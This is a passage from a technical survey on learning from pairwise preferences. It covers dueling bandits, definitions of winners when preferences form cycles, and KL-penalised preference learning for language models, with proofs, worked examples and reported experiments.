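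An algorithm that waits for an answer after every round needs a person available throughout. Their improved version instead collects trajectories until they would add enough information, then chooses a batch of pairs to send to the judge together. If there are ten features, trajectory feature vectors have length at most 1, and a batch ends whenever the information measure doubles, a million rounds need at most about 166 batches.

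In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, and careful choice of pairs greatly reduced the number of queries. These results are medians over ten runs. The preferences were generated from the task's reward function, so the test shows that the method learns when its assumptions about preferences hold, but not whether it would learn from people whose preferences violate them.

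*UBP2* (2026) plans with explicit bonuses for uncertainty about rewards and transitions, rather than with random draws as some other recent work does. Its proof bounds each episode's regret by those two uncertainties for the chosen policy. The proof for Preference-based Optimistic Planning is similar, but UBP2's learner assumes rewards.

Wang and colleagues place an interface between the judge and a standard reinforcement learning program. When the program requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks its confidence set of reward functions. If the functions roughly agree on the reward, the interface returns it without querying the judge. Otherwise, it asks the judge to compare the trajectory repeatedly with one fixed trajectory and uses the answers to update the set. The number of queries to the judge depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how many trajectories the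 program needs.

But the fixed trajectory comes from a random policy, so good trajectories will usually beat it easily, and the comparisons fall on the flat part of the logistic curve. The query bound contains the square of the inverse slope, which is about 480 million when rewards can differ by 10. Wu and Sun, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, compare each new policy with a recent one, which should keep more of the comparisons close.

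All of these computable methods bring back a reward model. For general preferences, Wang and colleagues have an efficient method only when the problem is tabular or linear and the judge's preference depends only on the final states of the two trajectories. They treat learning as a game between two players, each running an existing algorithm for rewards that an opponent can change from round to round. A final state could record the whole trajectory, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

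## Theory: when no option beats all the others

### Elimination in a cycle

Saha and Gaillard's elimination algorithm, RR-DB, removes an option once the data show that it loses to some remaining option. Their proof that the best option survives requires a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, and rock, paper, scissors has none. Suppose a judge always prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, and δ = 0.05. The algorithm compares the three pairs in turn, and it can first identify a pair's loser on their 35th comparison, when the confidence interval's half-width drops below one half. If rock and paper are the first pair in the cycle and paper and scissors the second, the algorithm removes rock in round 103 and paper in round 104. Scissors is the only option left, even though it lost all 34 of its comparisons with rock.

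In a three-way cycle, the survivor is always the option that loses to the first one removed. Here the order of the comparisons determines which option survives. In the noisier cycle, where each winning option wins only 60% of the time, removal takes about 1,230 comparisons of each pair and the survivor depends on chance, so each option survives in about a third of runs. The learner then names the survivor as the winner with 95% stated confidence. When scissors survives, its earlier comparisons with rock would show the mistake, but the rule doesn't use them once rock is removed.

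Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018) warn in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* of a different failure, in which an algorithm designed to find a Condorcet winner may reach no decision when there isn't one, even after many comparisons. Those comparisons are costly when a company tests search engines this way, because each one is a live experiment.

Elimination still gives a weaker guarantee. Whenever RR-DB's intervals are correct, its survivor belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Only a member can beat another member, so the last member on the candidate list cannot be removed. Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, use the top cycle as a definition of winning, alongside two stricter definitions from voting theory, the *uncovered set* and the *Banks set*. The uncovered set leaves out an option if some rival beats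 both it and everything it beats.

Their algorithms have regret of order log T under all three definitions, but the bounds contain a term of order 1/Δ² for each pair that includes a losing option, so near-ties between poor options make the bounds large. The top cycle is also a very loose standard, since rock, paper and scissors all meet it, and a long list of options may form a single cycle.

### Preferences as a game

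The von Neumann winner avoids the arbitrary choice by mixing options. The proof that one always exists uses the game mentioned earlier, in which two players each choose an option and the loser pays the winner. If the stake is 1, the first player's average payoff is

A(a,b) = 2P(a,b) − 1,

which is twice the gap. If the players draw their options from mixtures w and u, the average payoff is

A(w,u) = Σ w(a) u(b) A(a,b).

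Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that neither player loses anything by announcing a mixture first, as long as it is the right one:

max over w of min over u of A(w,u) = min over u of max over w of A(w,u) = v.

Swapping the players reverses the sign of every payoff, because A(w,u) = −A(u,w). The left-hand side therefore equals both v and −v, so v = 0. The mixture that attains the maximum on the left has an average payoff of at least 0 against every opponent, so it wins at least half the time. Dudík and colleagues point out that the proof does not assume transitivity.

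In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin (win rate minus loss rate) between the other two. Suppose option 1 always beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3 in 60% of comparisons, and option 3 beats option 1 in 51%. The margins are 1, 0.2 and 0.02, so options 1, 2 and 3 get weights of about 16%, 2% and 82%. Option 3 gets the most weight because the only option that beats it, option 2, always loses to option 1.

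This mixture is sensitive to tiny changes. If option 1 won 51% of its comparisons with option 3 instead of 49%, it would be the Condorcet winner, and the mixture would put all its weight on it. But the change makes little difference to performance, because even in the original cycle, a learner that always played option 1 would win at least 49% of the time against any rival. Many quite different mixtures can be nearly unbeaten, and a learner needs only one of them.

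The mixtures also tend to contain few options in practice. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices from a Microsoft dataset on web search. No von Neumann winner in the sample mixed more than five options, and the vast majority used one or three.

A learner can exploit this by eliminating only the options that cannot belong to the mixture. Bengs and colleagues describe one such algorithm, Sparse Sparring, which Balsubramani and co-authors published in 2016. If the von Neumann winner is unique and mixes s options, its regret is of order √(sT), plus a term that depends on the preference matrix but not on T. With three options in the mixture and 1,000 on the list, √(sT) is about 18 times smaller than √(KT).

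The "sparring" in the name refers to two bandit algorithms that play against each other, the device behind Versatile-DB. Dudík and colleagues apply it to policies. Let a_t and b_t be the two options that the algorithms choose in round t. Each algorithm guarantees that no single policy π would have earned more than R extra in its place. The two algorithms' payoffs cancel, so adding the guarantees gives

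Σ [A(π(x_t), a_t) + A(π(x_t), b_t)] ≤ 2R

for every policy π. With N policies, R is of order √(KT log(N/δ)), up to a constant.

However, Sparring needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, which rules it out for large policy classes. Dudík and colleagues also give faster methods that use a classification program to search the policies, but with regret that grows as T^(2/3). They left open whether one algorithm could be both fast and statistically optimal.

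### Best-response regret

The regret that Dudík and colleagues use compares the learner with one policy for the whole run, so a learner can have low regret and still be easy to beat. Suppose it plays rock for the first third of the run, paper for the second and scissors for the last. Any fixed option wins a third of its comparisons with the learner, ties a third and loses a third, so the learner's regret is zero. But an opponent who switched options whenever the learner did could win every comparison.

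Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, let the rival change its choice in every round. If the learner draws its two options from distributions ℓ_t and r_t, its *best-response regret* is

Σ over t of max over a of ½ [A(a, ℓ_t | x_t) + A(a, r_t | x_t)].

The rival knows the context x_t, the true preference function and the learner's probabilities, but not which options the learner will draw. A learner that always plays option 1 in the 60% cycle now has a regret of 0.2 in every round, because option 3 beats it 60% of the time. The same learner has no regret under the benchmark that Chen and colleagues use for Preference-based Optimistic Planning.

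The learner must randomise to keep this regret low. If it always plays rock in both places, the rival plays paper and earns 1. If it always plays rock and paper, the rival also plays paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, for an average of ½. Any pair the rival can predict adds at least ½ to the regret each round. For the same reason, the definition has to use the learner's probabilities instead of the options it draws. If the rival could see the draw first, even a learner that draws each option with probability one third would have a regret of at least T/2. Under the actual definition, that learner has no regret.

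A bound on best-response regret also bounds regret against any fixed option or mixture, including a Condorcet winner if there is one. With N policies, it also bounds Dudík and colleagues' measure, up to an extra term of order √(T log(N/δ)). But Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than T, whereas regret against a fixed set of policies can always be kept low.

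### Playing an optimistic game

One algorithm that Saha and Krishnamurthy describe, CCE-DB, applies confidence intervals to the game itself. For each pair, the learner has an estimated payoff Â(a,b) and a half-width C(a,b), which shrinks as √(log(KT)/n) after n comparisons. It adds them to form an optimistic matrix,

U(a,b) = Â(a,b) + C(a,b).

This matrix overestimates both players' payoffs, so they sum to U(a,b) + U(b,a) = 2C(a,b) instead of zero. A Nash equilibrium of such a game may be hard to compute, so CCE-DB instead uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which a linear program can find. This is a probability distribution p over pairs in which neither player could gain by committing to one fixed option before the draw. The learner then draws a pair from p, observes the result and updates the matrix.

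The regret bound follows in a few lines. Take any rival option i. Its true payoff against the left-hand player is at most its payoff under U, because U is optimistic. The equilibrium condition makes this at most Σ p(a,b) U(b,a), which the right-hand player already receives. By the same argument, i's payoff against the right-hand player is at most Σ p(a,b) U(a,b). Averaging the two gives

regret in the round ≤ Σ p(a,b) C(a,b).

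The right-hand side is the average half-width for the pair the learner is about to show. As in Preference-based Optimistic Planning, a round with high regret is therefore also informative. Summing the half-widths gives regret of order K√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

CCE-DB never eliminates an option. It keeps rock even when the learner is certain that paper beats it, because rock is the only option in the mixture that beats scissors. As the half-widths shrink towards zero, both players' probabilities approach those of a von Neumann winner.

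Saha and Krishnamurthy take this confidence-interval method from research on multi-step games, where Xie and colleagues and Bai and colleagues developed it in 2020. Sparring has a better regret bound for a plain list of options, √(KT), but the confidence-interval method is easier to extend to options with features. Its regret is of order d√T for linear preference functions with d features.

### MinMaxDB

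For a general function class, there may be no convenient interval for each pair. Saha and Krishnamurthy's main algorithm, MinMaxDB, replaces the confidence set with an online regression oracle, the kind of prediction routine that AURORA later adopted. In each round it

1. observes the context and obtains a predicted payoff Ŷ(a,b) for every pair,
2. finds probabilities p that satisfy a set of constraints,
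3. draws two options independently from p and shows them, and
4. gives the result to the oracle as a new training example.

AURORA borrows the same constraint for preferences without scores. For each option i, it is

Σ_b Ŷ(i,b) p(b) + 2/(γ p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

The first term is i's predicted payoff against the mixture. Suppose the predictions form the 60% cycle and γ = 100, so the limit is 0.15. Equal probabilities pass because each option has a predicted payoff of 0 and a second term of 0.06. Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% fail because option 3 has a predicted payoff of 0.14 against this mixture and a second term of 0.2.

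With these settings, the constraints also keep every option's probability at or above about 1.7%, because a predicted payoff is never below −1.

The minimax theorem also shows that suitable probabilities always exist. Here an opponent chooses i to maximize the left-hand side, and the learner chooses p to minimize it. The theorem allows the opponent to move first and announce a mixture q, which the learner can then copy. A mixture's predicted payoff against itself is zero, and the second terms average 2K/γ. The learner must also add a little uniform exploration so that no probability is zero, which raises the limit to 5K/γ. In practice, the learner finds p by solving a convex program with K unknowns, which takes time polynomial in K.

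The other half of the proof relates regret to prediction error. Let e(i,b) be the true payoff minus the predicted one. For any number e,

e ≤ (γ p(i)/4) e² + 1/(γ p(i)).

Apply this to each opponent b and average over the mixture. The prediction errors then add at most γ/4 times the average squared error on the pairs the learner draws, plus 1/(γ p(i)). The second term in the constraint is twice as large as this last quantity and absorbs it. Therefore

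regret in the round ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4) × average squared error.

Large errors on rarely played options could have little effect on the average squared error, so the constraint requires such options to do badly against the mixture.

If Reg bounds the oracle's total squared error over the run, total regret is at most 5KT/γ + γReg/4. Choosing γ = √(20KT/Reg) makes the two terms equal and gives

best-response regret ≤ √(5KT·Reg)

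for T of at least 4K·Reg. For N candidate functions, a suitable oracle has Reg of at most 2 log N. With three options, three candidates and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 574, or 0.057 per round. A rival that knew the learner's probabilities in every round could therefore win about 53% of the time on average.

For linear functions with d features, the bound grows as √(dKT), up to a logarithmic factor. For a plain list it grows as √(K³T), which is a factor of K worse than sparring. If the class passes linear scores through the logistic curve, the curve's flat ends are again a problem. The available oracles either have errors of order √T, which gives regret of order T^(3/4), or have a bound that contains the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope.

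MinMaxDB resolves the question that Dudík and colleagues left open, but only under realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy use an example with three options to show why this assumption is hard to remove. Option 1 always beats option 2 and ties with option 3, while option 2 beats option 3 by a tiny margin. To measure how far option 3 is from unbeaten, the learner must compare it with option 2, but showing option 2 adds regret because option 1 always beats it. If the margin is of order 1/√T, measuring it takes on the order of T comparisons. The standard fast methods for ordinary contextual bandits estimate every policy's regret this accurately, so they cannot be used here unchanged, though the example does not rule out a different method.

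Another limitation is having to list every option in every round. A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so language-model researchers solve the game by sampling answers, often with a penalty for departing from the reference model.

### Fitting the data afterwards

An online oracle must predict well on any sequence of comparisons, even one that an adversary chooses. An *offline* oracle only has to fit a dataset the learner has already collected, as standard machine-learning software does. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a study of ordinary contextual bandits, calls the offline requirement milder because statistics provides many more guarantees for it and the algorithms are simpler. However, earlier offline methods for those bandits have guarantees only when contexts are independent draws from one distribution.

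In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Saha and Schapire (2025) use offline oracles to learn from general preferences. Their method also solves a min-max problem with an added regularising term. In another version of the paper, they state a best-response regret bound of order K√T for finite lists, with the oracle's accuracy accounted for separately. They also cover continuous sets of options, where regret is of order √(dT) and d measures the dimension of the problem. MinMaxDB cannot handle such sets directly, because its constraints and regret bound both grow with K. The continuous method could matter more in practice than the change of oracle, since many real choices involve settings that vary smoothly.

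### The case for Borda and Copeland winners

A von Neumann winner is often a mixture of options, but some users need a single answer. The Borda and Copeland rules each pick a single option unless there is a tie. The two rules give different results on the earlier cycle, in which option 1 always beats option 2 and almost ties with option 3.

| Definition | Option 3 beats option 1 by 51% to 49% | Option 1 beats option 3 by 51% to 49% |
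|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | none | option 1 |
| Copeland | three-way tie | option 1 |
| Borda | option 1 | option 1 |
| Von Neumann | 16%, 2% and 82% | option 1 |

The Borda winner stays the same because a change of two percentage points hardly affects an average. An option's Borda score is also easy to estimate by comparing the option with randomly drawn opponents and recording how often it wins. The learner needs to estimate only K scores, even though the matrix has K(K−1)/2 unknowns. Averages also still make sense if preferences change from round to round, whereas a Condorcet winner would have to win in every round.

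Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) study this last case in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*. An adversary fixes a different preference matrix for every round in advance, and the learner competes with the option that has the highest total Borda score. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, draws both options independently from a distribution q over the K options. If option i appears on the left and beats option j, i gets a credit of 1/(K q(i) q(j)); otherwise it gets nothing. Dividing by the probabilities compensates for how rarely a pair appears, so i's average credit equals its win rate against an opponent drawn uniformly from all K options, including i itself. The algorithm then gives more probability to options with more credit.

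These credits become very large for rare pairs, so Dueling-EXP3 always mixes in some uniform exploration, about 3% for ten options and a million rounds. Its regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and Saha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in the worst case. Ignoring constants, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 21,500 in this example, while √(KT) is about 3,200.

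Borda regret is higher because the learner may have to keep showing options already found to be bad. Suppose options 1 and 2 are evenly matched, but option 1 beats a poor option 3 in 81% of comparisons and option 2 beats it in 79%. Option 1 then has the higher Borda score by 0.01. Comparing options 1 and 2 directly will never reveal this difference, so the learner must keep showing option 3. In general, finding a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² high-regret comparisons, while ignoring it adds regret of up to εT. The worst case is ε = T^(−1/3), where the regret from either choice is of order T^(2/3). Under the von Neumann definition, options 1 and 2 tie and the learner can show either.

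*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3) for options with d features even when preferences never change, so the adversary does not cause the T^(2/3) rate. If one option's average score stays ahead of the others by Δ, the achievable rate improves to K/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary bandits achieve K/Δ, which is 20 times smaller when Δ is 0.05.

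Regret rises further when the options shown affect what happens next, as in a series of recommendations. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* studies episodes with H steps and S states, with a comparison at each step. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the best possible regret is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for long runs. This is H^(1/3) times what it would be if the displayed pair had no effect on the next state, or about twice as much when H is ten. In the lower-bound example, the comparisons that reveal the Borda winner also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode.

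Copeland winners suit people who care which option wins each comparison but not by how much. Zoghi and colleagues give two algorithms for finding them. *Copeland Confidence Bound* picks an option that could still have the most wins and compares it with the opponent most likely to disprove this. It keeps a short list of opponents that have reliably beaten each option, so it does not have to search every option each time. If there are few Copeland winners and each has few losses, the algorithm's regret is of order K² + K log T, with constants that depend on the gaps. The K² term matters in practice because with 200 experiments running at once, as at the search engine Bing, K log T would still be smaller than K² even if T equalled the age of the universe in nanoseconds.

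Their other algorithm, *Scalable Copeland Bandits*, removes the K² term. To score an option, it draws a random opponent, repeats the comparison until one side has clearly won, and uses the result as a noisy estimate of how many opponents the option beats. This works better on long lists but wastes comparisons on near-ties between poor options. If two options were exactly tied, the comparisons would never end, and Saha and colleagues note that Copeland winners are impossible to learn without some assumption about gaps.

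Adding a copy of an option can change the Copeland winner as well as the Borda winner. Dudík and colleagues consider three options that beat each other in a cycle and all beat everything else on the list, so they are joint Copeland winners. Adding a copy of option 1 gives an extra win to option 3, which beats option 1, and makes option 3 the only Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner gives each of the three a third of the weight before the change, and afterwards it can split option 1's third between the two copies, so its behaviour does not change.

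The definitions can lead to entirely different winners. In a five-option example from Dudík and colleagues, option 4 is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, but the von Neumann winner is a mixture of only options 1, 2 and 3. The mixture beats option 4 in only about 52% of comparisons. Such conflicts seem rare in search data, where over 99.9% of the sampled von Neumann winners included at least one Copeland winner.

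### How much harder is this than learning from rewards?

Wang and colleagues ask whether learning from preferences is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. When preferences come from rewards, their interface lets an ordinary algorithm learn from comparisons, provided the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards it receives. Many standard algorithms already do, and they need the same number of episodes as they would with observed rewards.

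The human effort can still be large. For a problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps and a target error of 0.1 in total reward, suppose a judge compares individual actions by their immediate reward. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are two million episodes and, if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, about 100 million comparisons. The number of comparisons depends partly on how accurate the chosen algorithm needs its rewards to be.

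Wang and colleagues also show that rewards can be impossible to recover. Suppose a risky policy has a good outcome half the time and a bad one otherwise, while a safe policy always has a middling outcome. If the judge always picks the better of two outcomes, the comparisons show the order of the outcomes but not how far apart their rewards are, so they can't determine which policy has the higher average reward. The same problem arises if the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities is unknown.

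A general preference function avoids this problem because it measures how often one policy beats another. The risky policy beats the safe one half the time, so they tie. But win rates don't measure how much is at stake. If each comparison uses one outcome from each policy, a policy that does slightly better in 60% of cases and causes a disaster in the other 40% wins. People who want to avoid disasters would need a way to express how strong their preferences are.

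For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a multi-step two-player game. Each player acts in a separate copy of the environment, and a judge compares the two trajectories at the end. When preferences depend on whole trajectories, they solve the game by adapting an existing algorithm based on optimism and maximum likelihood, including in problems where the learner cannot see the full state. Learning is therefore still possible without rewards, but it is harder, mostly in computation, because their efficient method applies only when the judge compares final states.

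### Markov decision contests

Comparing individual moments instead of whole trajectories is one way to make the computation manageable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) define a *Markov decision contest*, in which the preference function compares one state-action pair with another. For example, a judge might prefer whichever of two robot movements is better on at least two of position, speed and stability. These preferences can form a cycle, which no assignment of rewards to individual movements can reproduce.

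Let x(s,a) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, and let M be the gap between two state-action pairs. One policy's average advantage over another is

Σ x(s,a) x′(s′,a′) M((s,a),(s′,a′)),

where x′ belongs to the other policy. A policy solves the contest if this sum is never negative, whatever the other policy. This is again a von Neumann winner, but one that compares moments from each policy's long-run behaviour.

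Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some policy that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, does as well as any policy that uses the full history. The proof assumes that each fixed rule for choosing actions eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. The payoff depends only on how a policy divides its time, and under this assumption policies without memory can achieve the same divisions as policies with memory.

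The same fact makes the contest easy to solve. A set of shares is achievable if they add up to one and, for every state, the share of time spent there equals the rate at which the policy enters that state. These are linear equations, so a rival's best response to a given policy is the solution of a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the contest into a single linear program. With 100 states and two actions, this program has 301 variables and 501 constraints, whereas a direct approach would have to consider all 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

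Colaço Carr and colleagues show that finding an exact solution takes polynomial time, as it does for an ordinary problem with rewards. For larger problems, they propose *Hedged Policy Iteration*, which approaches an optimal policy at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of iterations.

These results are about planning, and the linear program needs the preference function and the transition probabilities as inputs. The model also limits what a judge can express. A judge who cares about the order of events, such as whether a conversation's ending follows from its beginning, can't express this by comparing isolated moments unless the state records the full history, which again makes the number of states grow exponentially.

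## Theory for language models: learning close to a reference model

In the notation of the earlier sections, a language model is a policy π that gives answer a to prompt x with probability π(a|x). Developers usually penalise it for moving away from the reference model π₀.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give two main reasons for the penalty. A preference function fitted to the reference model's answers is accurate only for similar answers, and the people who label comparisons are sometimes careless or unrepresentative. The penalty also changes which policy is best and how fast a learner can find it.

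### The penalised game

Two policies, π and ρ, answer the same prompt. Each earns its probability of winning the comparison and pays for its Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the reference model. A single payoff describes the game:

J(π,ρ) = P(π,ρ) − KL(π,π₀)/η + KL(ρ,π₀)/η,

averaged over prompts. The first player maximises J and the second minimises it. The strength of the penalty is 1/η, which was β in the formula for direct preference optimization, so a large η means a weak penalty. Without any penalty, the solution is the von Neumann winner.

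The unpenalised game can have many equilibria, since any split between identical answers does equally well. The penalty leaves only one because KL is strictly convex, so an even blend of two different policies has a lower penalty than their average. Suppose π and π′ were different equilibrium policies for the first player. Both would earn the same payoff v against an equilibrium opponent. Their even blend would have the average of their win rates and a penalty below their average, so it would earn more than v, which no policy can do against an equilibrium opponent. Therefore π and π′ must be the same. Swapping the two players' policies gives another equilibrium, and since there is only one, both players must use the same policy, π*. Ye and colleagues prove this last step and take uniqueness from earlier work by Munos and colleagues.

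To find π*, fix the opponent at π* and let f(a) = P(a,π*) be the win rate of answer a against it. For any policy π,

Σ π(a) f(a) − KL(π,π₀)/η = [log Z − KL(π,π_f)]/η,

where π_f(a) = π₀(a) exp(ηf(a))/Z and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The right-hand side is largest when π = π_f. At equilibrium the best reply to π* is π* itself, so

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(η P(a,π*|x)) / Z(x).

This is the formula behind direct preference optimization with a win rate in place of the reward. But the win rate depends on π*, so π* appears on both sides of the equation.

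With two answers, A and B, the equation is easy to solve. If A beats B with probability 1/2 + Δ, then A's win rate against any mixture of the two is exactly Δ higher than B's. The odds of A under π* are therefore its odds under π₀ times exp(ηΔ). For example, if the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and A beats B 80% of the time, then Δ = 0.3 and the odds of A change from 1/4 to exp(0.3η)/4.

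| η | Share of A at equilibrium | How often "always A" beats the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 72% |
| 10 | 83% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 50.3% |

The equilibrium π* is unbeaten only when the penalties are included in the score. If they are left out, a rival can win most comparisons against π*. However, a rival that always gives the same answer, which has probability q under the reference model, can beat π* by at most log(1/q)/η. Long answers have very small probabilities, so this bound is useful only when η is large. For example, the bound is 0.25 when q = e⁻¹⁰⁰ and η = 400.

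A Bradley–Terry reward would give a different policy under the same penalty. The reward difference between A and B is log 4, so with η = 1 the odds of A quadruple and its share is 50% instead of 25%. Ye and colleagues point out that using log-odds instead of probabilities in the payoff would recover the usual reward objective whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds.

With more answers, one way to solve the equation is to start from the reference model and repeatedly put the current policy into the right-hand side. For the three-option 60% cycle, with η = 10 and a reference model that gives the options 60%, 20% and 20%, this converges to about 54%, 16% and 30%. Option 3 gains because it beats option 1, which has the highest probability under the reference model. But the iteration can fail when the penalty is weak. If the reference model gives all three options equal probability, the policies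 spiral away from the equilibrium once η exceeds about 17.

### Choosing the second answer for its uncertainty

Ye and colleagues first consider learning from a fixed dataset. Their method fits a preference function by maximum likelihood, builds a least-squares confidence set around it, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff over every function in the set and every rival policy. With n comparisons, the error is of order √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data cover comparisons between π* and its possible rivals.

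For language models, C is probably enormous. Ye and colleagues tested this by treating answers from Gemma-7B-it as possible training data for a smaller model, Gemma-2B-it. The average KL divergence between the two models was 456, so a typical answer from one was around e⁴⁵⁶ times less likely under the other. The researchers conclude that a learner has to collect new comparisons as its policy changes.

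Their online algorithm works in rounds. In each round it

1. fits a preference function P̂ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood,
2. computes the equilibrium π̂ of the penalised game under P̂,
3. picks a second policy, the *enhancer*, whose comparison with π̂ is the most uncertain, and
4. draws one answer from each policy for a large batch of prompts and asks the judge to compare them.

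The uncertainty in step 3 is a ratio,

Γ(π̂,ρ) = max over P of |P(π̂,ρ) − P̂(π̂,ρ)| / √(λ + S(P)).

Here S(P) is the squared distance between P and P̂ on past comparisons, averaged within each batch and summed over rounds, and λ is a small constant. The confidence set consists of the functions for which λ + S(P) is at most some B². Every function in the set, including the true one, therefore differs from P̂ by at most BΓ on the pair (π̂,ρ). The enhancer is the opponent that maximizes this bound.

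The proof that this works is short. Since π̂ is the equilibrium under P̂, no rival can push its estimated payoff below 1/2. The true payoff differs from the estimate only in the win rate, because the penalties are known and cancel. For any rival ρ, then,

1/2 − J(π̂,ρ) ≤ P̂(π̂,ρ) − P(π̂,ρ) ≤ BΓ(π̂,ρ) ≤ BΓ(π̂,enhancer).

Preference-based Optimistic Planning, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, chose both policies for their uncertainty. Here the first policy is the best guess, and only the second explores.

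The squared ratios, each capped at 1, sum to at most d over the whole run, where d is the *eluder coefficient*, a relative of the eluder dimension. So after 2d rounds, at least one round must have a squared ratio of 1/2 or less. Large batches make B small. With d = 10, 1,000 candidate functions, and both the target error and δ at 0.05, the theorem requires 20 rounds of about two million comparisons each. It guarantees only that at least one of the 20 policies is good, and the algorithm uses a validation set to find it.

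Nobody can search all language models for the most uncertain opponent, so Ye and colleagues sample four answers from π̂, hold a tournament among them, and use the winner as the enhancer's answer. This keeps the enhancer close to π̂ but drops the confidence set, because the tournament selects answers for quality and doesn't measure how much the plausible preference functions disagree. The tournament also can't select an answer that π̂ never gives. They approximate the equilibrium with self-play IPO, which trains the model on labelled pairs of its own answers.

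Their experiment started from Zephyr-SFT, a model with seven billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. A preference model based on LLaMA3-8B replaced the human judge. According to this judge, the online model beat a model trained offline with IPO in 78% of comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to a different set of prompts, the online model won 17.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's own answers, against 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline direct preference optimization. The online method used both fresh data and an enhancer, so we can't tell from these results how much the enhancer contributed.

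Ye and colleagues also compared a pairwise preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, training both from the same LLaMA3-8B model on the same data. The pairwise model picked the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning tests, and the reward model did so in 87.8%. Their scores in the other three categories were within two points of each other. The advantage in reasoning need not come from cycles in the preferences, since reading two solutions side by side may make mistakes easier to spot.

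### Learning without a confidence set

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the learner does not need the enhancer. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the equilibrium under the currently fitted preference function and the other from the reference model, then refits the function. It never computes a confidence set, though the proof uses one. Regret, the sum over T rounds of the shortfall 1/2 − J against the best rival in each round, grows only as log T, whereas the result of Ye and colleagues implies regret of order √T.

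Part of the explanation is that the penalty keeps every possible equilibrium close to the reference model. For any preference function, the equilibrium π* has the form π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(ηf(a))/Z, with f between 0 and 1. The ratio π*(a)/π₀(a) therefore lies between e^(−η) and e^η. If a candidate equilibrium often gives an answer, the reference model must occasionally give it too, so samples from the reference model provide some information about every answer that could matter.

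The penalty also reduces the loss from small estimation errors. It makes the policy change smoothly with the estimates, and the payoff is flat near its peak, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, a slightly wrong estimate can switch the learner from one answer to another, and the loss is proportional to the error itself. In the two-answer example with η = 10, estimating Δ as 0.2 instead of 0.3 lowers the payoff by 0.010, while estimating it as 0.25 lowers it by 0.002. After t comparisons the squared error is of order 1/t, and summing this over T rounds gives a total loss of order log T.

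The same reasoning applies to a fixed dataset. Greedy learning needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons, instead of 1/ε², to reach an error of ε if the data cover the reference model's answers.

The drawback is how the bound depends on the penalty. Wu and colleagues state their theorem with a factor of e^η, but the last step of the proof has

4ηe^(3η)(4η²e^(6η) + 1),

which grows roughly as e^(9η). Even at η = 1 it is about 130,000. With d = 10, 1,000 candidate functions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the regret bound is then about 25 million, far more than any learner could lose in 10,000 rounds.

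Some of this dependence has an intuitive cause. Suppose one answer always beats the rest, which tie with each other. With η = 20, that answer makes up half of the equilibrium's output even if the reference model produces it only once in 22,000 attempts. A learner that relies on the reference model for exploration may need many samples to find it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

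The simulations used six options, random contexts and η = 1, with five runs per method. Under general preferences, regret was similar for greedy sampling and for tournaments with one or three sampled answers, though slightly higher for greedy sampling. The simulations left out the uncertainty-maximising enhancer because it was too hard to compute. With η = 1, every possible equilibrium is within a factor of 2.7 of the reference model, which leaves little to discover by exploring. Simulations with η = 2 and η = 3 covered only the greedy method.

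### Generalized bilinear preferences

The squared-error argument of Wu and colleagues depends on the exact formula for the KL equilibrium. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that other penalties work too. Their preference function is

P(a,b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where φ(a) is a vector of d features describing answer a, and μ is a known increasing curve such as the logistic. This is the earlier model built from products of two options' features, now passed through a curve. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score.

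Two features are enough to represent a cyclic preference. For example, three answers can be spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, with the score for a pair equal to c times the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second. With c = 0.47 and the logistic curve, each answer beats the next 60% of the time. More complicated patterns need a matrix of higher rank.

Let π̂ be the equilibrium under the estimated matrix, and let X be its shortfall against its best rival, π̃. Let D be the distance between the two policies and e the typical error of the estimated matrix on answers from π̂. The proof combines two facts:

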